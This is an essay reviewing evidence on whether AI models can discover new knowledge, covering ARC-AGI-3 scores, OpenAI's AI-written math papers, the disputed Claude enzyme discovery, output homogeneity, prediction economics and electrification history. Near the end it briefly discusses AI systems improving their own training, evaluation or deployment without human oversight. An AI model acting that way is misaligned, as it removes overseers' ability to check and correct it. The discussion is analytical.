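This result fits the view that models are better at imitation than at innovation, but it is weak evidence of a permanent limit. GPT-4 was about nine points behind the children, and the other models trailed GPT-4 by much more than that. Choosing one of three objects is also much easier than thinking of the teapot unprompted.

Kosoy and others in the group also studied how children learn about cause and effect. Preschoolers played with a virtual machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. The machine sometimes needs one blicket and sometimes two at once, so the children had to work out the rule as well as which objects were blickets. They did this quite well after some free play. Language models of the time struggled even when given a written record of what the children had seen.

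GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with newer models in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*. The models reliably recognised machines that needed only one blicket, but often missed the rule that two must be present together, even when the evidence for it was just as good. Adults have a similar bias. The models improved when a procedure made them list possible rules and eliminate those the evidence contradicted.

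### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests exploration more directly. It consists of unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, so a player has to try actions to find out what they do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but the best of the leading models scored 0.5% at release.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the text the model works with. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models. The gap suggests that the harness can greatly affect the score, so it is safer to credit these results to the model and harness together.

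A system that wins most of these games must do something like what Yiu and colleagues call truth-seeking, at least within a game. But somebody designed each game to have a solution, which is not true of most scientific questions.

### Mathematics that nobody had written down

An open problem in mathematics is a harder test, provided that it really is open. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the claim was false. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. This was useful work, but GPT-5 had located known solutions,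 as a very good library catalogue would, rather than discovered new ones.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of the same unreleased model, and grouped them into 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

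Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts almost immediately, on 7 October, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

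Many of the others come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results have such a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

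A Lean proof is strong evidence, but it can prove the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" to include every odd number, Lean would accept a trivial proof, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Mathematicians therefore still have to read the definitions, which isn't always easy with these manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

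If even a modest share of the checked results hold up, the claim that models only transmit existing knowledge is wrong for mathematics. The published papers the model learned from did not contain the answers, and even if it combined methods from those papers, most human proofs also combine known methods. The claim would be easier to defend if people supplied more than OpenAI acknowledged. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

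It is also unclear who chose the questions, because OpenAI did not publish its prompts. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. According to Infobae, the company did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. Who chose the questions matters because Farrell and colleagues count designing novel goals among an intelligent agent's abilities, and choosing a question is a small example.

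Finding a proof does not by itself make a system an agent. In 1976, mathematicians used a computer to check the many cases in the proof of the four colour theorem, and few people would say the computer had aims. A dog pursues goals but makes no mathematical discoveries, so being an agent doesn't require the ability to make them.

### An enzyme system with two claimants

In biology, what the machine contributed became a matter of public dispute. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. It first drew attention as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA, and Claude had found a similar-looking pattern.

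Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain why Anthropic tried agents for this. Ordinary search programs sort DNA by features that researchers choose in advance, so they miss oddities of any other kind. A human expert can notice such oddities but can't read billions of sequences. The agents' search went roughly as follows:

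1. Researchers told Claude to look in public databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.
2. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the best 20.
3. One agent was reading the raw DNA beside an enzyme's gene when it noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 letters long. As Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, describes, it counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature.
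4. Human scientists carried out laboratory tests.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, but that Anthropic claimed Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and a neighbouring protein of unknown function. Anthropic named the combination ART.

The laboratory evidence is also limited. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), the team reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment and found that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules during infection. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNA molecules there too. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these molecules. Nobody knows what ART does, and there is no evidence that it edits genes.

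The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that the finding matched his team's work and that they had been sharing their research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 data as Anthropic. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

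Mestre calls the two results "essentially the same finding" in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. But he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that earlier knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

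If Mestre's dates are right, he saw the pattern first and deserves credit for it. But Claude could still have found it independently, because the data were public and scientists often make the same discovery separately. For the claim that models only transmit, the important question is whether Claude relied on his unpublished work, not who saw the pattern first. No public evidence shows that it did, but outsiders can't rule it out because his drafts are private and Anthropic holds the training records.

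Morris and colleagues' method for measuring memorisation could help a little here. If Claude needed far fewer bits to encode Mestre's drafts than to encode similar unpublished writing, that would suggest the drafts were in its training data. The test would need Anthropic and Mestre to cooperate, and a negative result would not be conclusive, because a model can pick up an idea without retaining the wording.

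The prediction view makes it unsurprising that a model trained to predict DNA sequences detects repeats, since a repeat makes the next letters easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues trace this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The economists' version of the prediction view fits less well because it leaves judgement to people, whereas here the agents decided which candidates were interesting, although researchers had told them what kind of thing to look for.

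A compression program such as gzip would also detect the repeats, but the agent needed biological knowledge to recognize that repeats are unusual beside this kind of enzyme and that the pattern resembles CRISPR. It presumably got that knowledge mostly from published research.

The cultural view draws attention to the people behind the result, including those who filled the databases, ran the 2022 experiment and wrote the literature. If Claude used Mestre's drafts, the case would be a very clear example of a company profiting from information without crediting the person who produced it. If it didn't, Claude still drew largely on human knowledge but made the observation itself. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts".

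People who see AI as normal technology would stress how much work remains. The search took 21 hours, but finding out what ART does will take far longer, and developing a useful treatment, if one is possible, will take longer still. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary", though he also predicted profound progress against diseases in the near future.

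### Sameness within and between models

A model can repeat itself without resembling other models, which complicates the prediction about uniformity. If two people separately ask a model with the true probabilities for the kettle sentence (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8), they get the same word with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64, or about 34%. If developers reward one answer until its probability is 97% and the others have 1% each, the chance of a match rises to about 94%.

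Now suppose that one company rewards "shelf" and another rewards "floor". Two users of the same model still nearly always get the same answer, but users of different models agree only about 2% of the time. People across society would still get both answers, even though each model is very repetitive.

Farrell and colleagues expect some uniformity because models are most accurate about common situations. But a model that reproduced the true probabilities exactly would be as varied as the text it learned from. At least some of the sameness must therefore come from errors about rare cases, from post-training or from the settings for sampling words, and developers can change some of these.

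In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much models repeat themselves and how much they resemble each other. They collected about 26,000 real questions with many possible good answers, such as requests for stories or ideas. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river", and most of the rest compared time to a weaver. The models repeated themselves even at settings meant to encourage variety, and models from different companies sometimes used the same phrases.

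This suggests that switching to another company's chatbot adds less variety than users might hope. The cause is unclear, but the models may have learned from much the same text, from each other's output or from ratings that reward similar answers.

Users can also miss variety that does exist. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) compare chatbots with encyclopedias, whose signed entries readers can trace to an author and dispute. A chatbot may give different answers on different occasions, but someone who asks once sees a single fluent answer and doesn't learn which views were common or rare in the training text. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. They treat the loss of sources as a consequence of how the models work, which citations added afterwards can't fully repair. This seems right about what a model draws from its weights, but less so when an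 agent looks something up, since the user can then open the source.

### From writers to a culture

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4 and others could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by about 8% and for usefulness by about 9%, and the least creative writers gained most. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the help, but the stories written with GPT-4's ideas were more similar to each other.

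The experiment isolates the effect of the ideas well, but it differs from a society in important ways. The writers who got help all got it from the same model, for one short task, and couldn't see that others were writing similar stories. Published authors can notice this and change direction. People also copied each other before AI, so a fair comparison would set 500 similar cover letters written with AI against the letters applicants used to write with the same few handbooks.

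In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) found evidence of the opposite across a whole culture, professional Go. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed the best humans, the players' decisions improved and they made more moves that nobody had played before. Go may be a favourable case. Players get a clear result from every game, and they have much more reason to risk something new than someone writing a cover letter does, because they want to surprise opponents who study the same programs.

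## Cheap prediction and general-purpose technologies in economic theory and history

Economists often start analysing a new technology by asking what it makes cheaper. When coffee gets cheaper, people buy more coffee and sugar and less tea. *Prediction Machines* (2018), by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, applies this reasoning to prediction, defined broadly as filling in missing information. Cheaper prediction should lower the value of people's own predictions, as cheaper coffee lowers the value of tea. It should also raise the value of the other things a decision requires, which are data, the ability to act, and judgement of the outcomes.

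Agrawal and colleagues give London's taxi drivers as an example of people who lost out. For decades, drivers studied for two to four years to learn the city's addresses and the shortest routes between them. A phone app now predicts the best route for anyone, so the drivers' skill has lost much of its market value even though it hasn't declined.

When American judges decide on bail, they have to predict whether a defendant will flee or commit a crime, and weigh this risk against the harm of jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. Agrawal and colleagues cite simulations in which software made the prediction. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same rate of jailing, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Better predictions make either result possible, but someone still has to choose between less crime and less jailing.

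### When a better forecast is worth nothing

In this theory, a forecast has value only if it can improve a decision, which requires someone to know the payoffs. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses card fraud as an example. Suppose a bank must approve or refuse $200 payments, of which 4% are fraudulent. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $200, and refusing an honest customer loses it some goodwill. New software sorts the payments into two equal groups, one with a 1% risk of fraud and one with a 7% risk. The table shows the best policy and the bank's average loss per payment.

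| Cost of refusing an honest customer | Without the software | With the software | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Refuse all: $0.96 | Refuse all: $0.96 | $0 |
| $10 | Approve all: $8.00 | Refuse only the riskier group: $5.65 | $2.35 |
| $50 | Approve all: $8.00 | Approve all: $8.00 | $0 |

In the middle row, approving a payment from the riskier group costs 7% × $200 = $14 on average, while refusing it costs 93% × $10 = $9.30, so the bank refuses. The software is equally accurate in all three rows but saves money only in this one. A bank can't tell which row it is in unless it has worked out what an annoyed customer costs. If that cost is really $50 and the bank refuses the riskier group anyway, its average loss rises from $8 to $24.25.

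In the more general formal model, a decision maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that does well in some circumstances and badly in others. Judgement means working out which circumstances suit the risky action, and it takes time. Without any judgement, the decision maker will stay with the safe action even after a perfect forecast, so the forecast has no value. People who are willing to exercise judgement benefit from having the forecast first, because they can ignore circumstances that won't occur. Prediction and judgement therefore usually raise each other's value. However, people whose judgement is already very quick and reliable gain less from the forecast, because they can think through every possibility in advance. Agrawal and colleagues also found that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

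In the model, only people can exercise judgement, because no AI of the time could work out what people value. That assumption is weaker now, because post-training on people's ratings already teaches language models something about what people prefer. A program could also estimate part of the $10 in the table from past records of how many customers leave after a refusal. But those records don't show how much the bank ought to care about a customer who is stranded abroad without money and stays with the bank anyway. The part of judgement that remains with people may be smaller than the theory suggests, and may have more to do with responsibility than with skill.

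### Radiologists since 2016

Radiology became the standard test case in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "we should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to outperform them within five years.

Agrawal and colleagues replied that image-recognition software directly affected only two of the 29 tasks on an official American list of what radiologists do. Radiologists also choose examinations, supervise technologists, explain results to other doctors and weigh the harm of an unnecessary biopsy against that of a missed tumour. The economists did not conclude that the profession was safe. Other staff might take over some of these tasks, and cheaper readings could reduce the need for radiologists or lead doctors to order many more scans. This was sensible, but it made the theory compatible with almost any later result.

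In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a team led by the economist Nikhil Agarwal tested whether radiologists read scans better when they also have a good prediction. It gave professional radiologists chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both were based on the same X-ray. The team concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these errors, it would usually be better to give a case either to the AI or to a person than to both.

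MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening in more than 100,000 women, came closer to dividing the work in this way. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but in the trial, software scored the images and sent most of the low-risk ones to a single reader. Radiologists with AI support detected 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings than those without it. So the gain from a prediction depends heavily on how a hospital organises the work around it.

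Demand for radiologists has grown in the meantime. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology training posts that year, and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same decade, so the real increase in pay was much smaller.

Hinton was clearly wrong about the date and about demand, but the reasons are less clear. Ageing populations need more scans, and rules on liability and insurance favour reports signed by a human. In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan says that the profession's projected growth doesn't seem to come from any identified ability at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If he is right, counting affected tasks, as the economists did, is a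 poor way to forecast employment. Most tools of this period detected only one or a few conditions, so the case is also weak evidence about future software that could produce a whole report.

### What counts as a general-purpose technology

In a second book, *Power and Prediction* (2022), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb moved from single decisions to whole organisations. They argue that adding better predictions to an existing procedure brings modest gains, and that the large gains come from redesigning the organisation around those predictions. They mainly compare AI with electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology.

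Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the concept of a general-purpose technology in 1995. A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that makes research and development in those sectors more productive. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg say that most such technologies open up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). Electric motors, for example, made better factories possible, but engineers still had to design them.

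David and Wright were uneasy about how widely economists had begun to use the term "general-purpose technology". Published lists included the waterwheel, lasers, mass production and even chemical engineering, and they doubted that history had been long enough for so many revolutions. AI fits the definition fairly well, but so do technologies of very different importance, so we can infer little from the label about how large AI's effects will be or when they will come.

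### Electric motors in American factories

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to the History News Network. Yet *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) points out that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. The factory share was 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and about 78% in 1929.

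Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used the accounts of engineers and factory owners to explain what happened in between. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected these to the machines. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. A breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. The machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if this meant carrying materials back and forth between them. Electric power changed this arrangement in three stages:

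1. In the 1880s and early 1890s, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts in place. In textile mills, one large motor might drive more than a thousand looms.
2. From the 1890s, they used several motors, each with a shorter shaft for a group of machines. A department could now run or stop separately, and coal use typically fell by 20–25%.
3. Finally, they gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Machines could then stand in the order of the work, cranes could carry materials overhead, and buildings could be lighter because their roofs no longer held up the shafts.

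Factories gained much more from the new layouts than from saving energy, since fuel or purchased electricity was usually between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of production. In 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

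If engineers knew this by 1901, other factors must have slowed the spread of single-motor machines. One was the cost of the motors. A motor shared by a group of machines could be fairly small because the machines rarely all needed full power at once, while separate motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity. David and Wright put more weight on the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them would have been unprofitable. Electricity from regional power companies also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914, partly because these companies had largely escaped regulation by individual towns and could build larger networks. Many firms got the chance to start afresh during the investment boom of the 1920s. Even then the change was incomplete, and Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that kept its line shafts until 1962.

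The results appeared in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification together with changes in the labour market, which popular versions of the story usually leave out. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and workers changed jobs less often. The forty-year wait was therefore partly a result of American politics and labour markets, so we shouldn't assume that every such technology must go through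 the same delay.

### Steam and computers

Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam added little to British productivity growth until well into the nineteenth century, when better engines made steam power much cheaper.

Computers are a more recent comparison. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Some economists thought the statistics missed the gains, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. David thought the gains were real but the change would take decades, because it needed new skills, organisations, laws and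 habits.

American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s but slowed again after about ten years. The history of the computer therefore supports the claim that productivity gains are delayed better than the claim that a long period of rapid growth will follow.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, attributes part of such delays to gaps in official statistics. Firms have to invest in training, new procedures and reorganisation to use a general-purpose technology well, and the statistics miss much of this investment.

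Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures around AI, so output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, because the new procedures aren't counted as output. When the ten return, the 100 workers make 115 units with the new procedures, and measured productivity jumps by 28%. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J. Measured productivity growth is too low at first and too high later, since part of the jump is the return on an investment that the statistics never recorded.

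Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would put the level of American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figure by the end of 2017. They inferred the size of that investment largely from firms' market values, which is reasonable in normal times but risky if share prices are in a bubble.

Weak productivity figures are compatible with a successful technology, as the J-curve shows, but also with a failing one, because ten workers who spend a year on a project cause the same dip whether or not the project is useful. David makes a similar point about "blind alleys", which use up resources before firms abandon them. Anyone who explains today's figures by a J-curve therefore needs separate evidence that the hidden investment is worth something.

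### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) asks how much AI could add to American total factor productivity over ten years. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain is roughly the share of the economy that those tasks make up multiplied by the average cost saving. Acemoglu filled in the numbers as follows:

- *Share of tasks.* AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of these within ten years. Together this gives 0.20 × 0.23, or about 4.6% of the economy.
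- *Cost saving.* Experiments on writing and customer support suggested that AI saves about 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
- *Result.* 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, a gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

He then lowered the figure to about 0.53% because the experiments had studied easy-to-learn tasks, and AI would probably save less on harder ones.

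The inputs are easier to dispute than the multiplication. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to build a system for each use, while a language model can handle many kinds of task without being rebuilt. If firms found AI profitable for all the affected tasks, the formula would give about 2.9%. If the overall cost saving were also 30%, it would give 6%. The calculation also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, on which most of the more optimistic forecasts depend.

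Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used a similar method and reached a far higher figure. Claude examined 100,000 conversations and estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI had cut this time by about 80%. Anthropic calculated that if the whole economy adopted such models over ten years, American labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. Acemoglu used a different measure from labour productivity, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

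There are good reasons to think 1.8% is too high for the models it covers. Claude estimated how much time it had saved, the conversations don't show how long people later spent checking and correcting the work, and people choose to bring a chatbot the tasks it is good at. On the other hand, Anthropic assumed that models would not improve for ten years, which is very unlikely. Both estimates are projections, and the gap between them shows how much they depend on assumptions about adoption and capability.

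### How far the electric comparison reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of electrification to argue that AI's effects will also take decades, but economists chose the few past cases after their outcomes were known. David (1989), who did most to develop the comparison, warned in *The Modern Productivity Paradox in a Not-Too Distant Mirror* against reading it too literally. People study the dynamo because it eventually succeeded. In the 1960s, a supporter of nuclear power could have used the same story to explain why electricity was not yet too cheap to meter, but electricity has never become that cheap. Slow early gains are therefore weak evidence that large ones will follow.

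The best reply is that the history helps explain how a technology's benefits are delayed, but doesn't predict how long the delay will last. Devine's engineers described why a motor attached to an old shaft achieved little, and we can check whether a hospital or a law firm is in a similar position today. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements over whether AI will transform society rest more on how people interpret technological history than on technical facts. This seems broadly right, but the disagreements would narrow if people argued about particular obstacles instead of history in general.

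Old factories were one such obstacle, and AI mostly lacks an equivalent. Owners had to replace shafts, motors and sometimes whole buildings, while an office can start using a language model on the computers it already has. AI companies need enormous new data centres, but their customers don't have to build them. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, also treats rapid spread through software as one of the signs that AI may break with earlier patterns. Defenders of the comparison can answer that computers also ran on software, yet their gains still took decades. Old databases, job descriptions and approval rules can be as hard to replace as line shafts. This answer is good for a hospital or a government department, but weaker for a new company, which has no old systems to replace, just as the new factories of the 1920s had no shafts.

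AI also differs from electricity in that it can do some research itself. Electricity only helped researchers, as general-purpose technologies do by definition. AI systems now prove theorems and write much of the code for their successors, so AI might speed up its own improvement. Makrehchi proposes testing for this by checking whether systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight.

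Narayanan told O'Reilly that even recursive self-improvement would follow the historical pattern, because companies would still have to turn better models into products, and people and institutions would still have to adapt. This argument is persuasive for most of the economy. A new drug, for example, still needs clinical trials, however quickly a machine designs it. The argument is least persuasive for AI companies, which can use a better training method without waiting for anyone else to reorganise.

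## The argument that AI is a normal technology

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will probably spread slowly, as electric power did. Their prediction that large effects will take decades depends partly on their policy recommendations being followed, because governments and companies that let AI systems act without restriction could bring about a very different future. They call the prediction their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. The essay does not cover military AI.

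### A coding tool from model to profession

Narayanan and Kapoor divide what people loosely call AI progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread and adjustment that follow. In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of a product. The table follows such a tool through the stages.

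| Stage | What happens | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A language model learns to write code | Computing power, cost, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A company builds an editor or agent that reads a project's files, runs tests and corrects errors | Unreliable models, and knowledge that firms never wrote down |
| Adoption | Programmers try the tool and learn what to trust it with | Habits and learning time |
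| Diffusion | Firms change how they plan, check and take responsibility for software | Reorganisation, liability and law |

Faster progress at one stage does not remove the limits on later stages. Suppose a new kind of tool takes one year to invent, two to turn into a product, three for programmers to learn and 14 for firms to reorganise around. A breakthrough that made invention instant would only cut the total from 20 years to 19.

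The limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program from the health-software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

A company can release AI software to hundreds of millions of people on the same day, which removes one delay that earlier technologies faced. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion, which depends on how much people use the model and for what. They think instant deployment makes AI feel faster than earlier technologies. People who bought a home computer in the 1990s had often waited years for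 prices to fall and had practised using one at work, whereas people today have to decide whether to use each new AI feature as soon as they hear of it.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor applied the framework to programmers in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They describe software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a result for which the engineers are accountable. They argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer but left the other two largely unchanged. As evidence, they cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

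The outer layers can limit the total gain. For example, if writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time and becomes instant, the engineer can finish at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times, as much work. The studies that Narayanan and Kapoor cite put the share of time spent on coding between 9% and 61%, so the maximum gain ranges from 10% to 156%, depending on the job.

They argue that better models won't compress the outer layers. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can delegate it, so the valuable decisions become those AI still can't make. On delivery, they say today's agents are too unreliable for a team to release important code it doesn't understand. If that changed, society could still choose to hold people accountable through norms and law, as liability rules already do to a large extent. The engineer would then resemble a crane operator, controlling a machine that does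 the heavy lifting.

The argument about delivery therefore depends on models being unreliable now and on people collectively choosing to keep checking their output later. People could make that choice, but a firm that skipped the checks would save money, so someone would have to enforce them.

### Generality, reliability and test scores

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they call the ladder of generality, in which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. To filter spam, for example, programmers once had to write rules. With machine learning, they only had to collect labelled examples, and with a language model, a sentence of instructions may be enough. The ladder is their response to some people's expectation that general AI will make products unnecessary because a single system would do everything without further development.

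The ladder works well for translation and games. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and its mistakes hurt no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. This took over two decades because companies had to make each version safe enough before they could put more cars on the road.

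Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability–reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can sometimes do and what it does dependably. The gap widens quickly as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make an agent useful suddenly, which is harder to reconcile with gradual change.

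Benchmarks mostly miss these problems. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of American bar exam takers, but the exam tests knowledge of the law far more than the skills of a practising lawyer. Sorting requests by area of law is easy to score, but preparing a court filing is harder to score because it has no single correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the tasks that are easiest to test tend to be the least like professional work. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure.

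Narayanan and Kapoor prefer studies in which professionals do realistic work with and without an AI product. In April 2026, they and many others introduced CRUX, a project to evaluate AI on long, messy tasks. Their criticism of exams is sound, but it shows only that a high score is weak evidence of usefulness. It gives no independent reason to think the ability is missing.

### Intelligence and power

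People who warn about superintelligence often place species on a scale of intelligence, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, and expect AI to go far beyond humans. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure the intelligence of different species on one scale. They also consider intelligence the wrong quantity to focus on, because what matters to society is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools.

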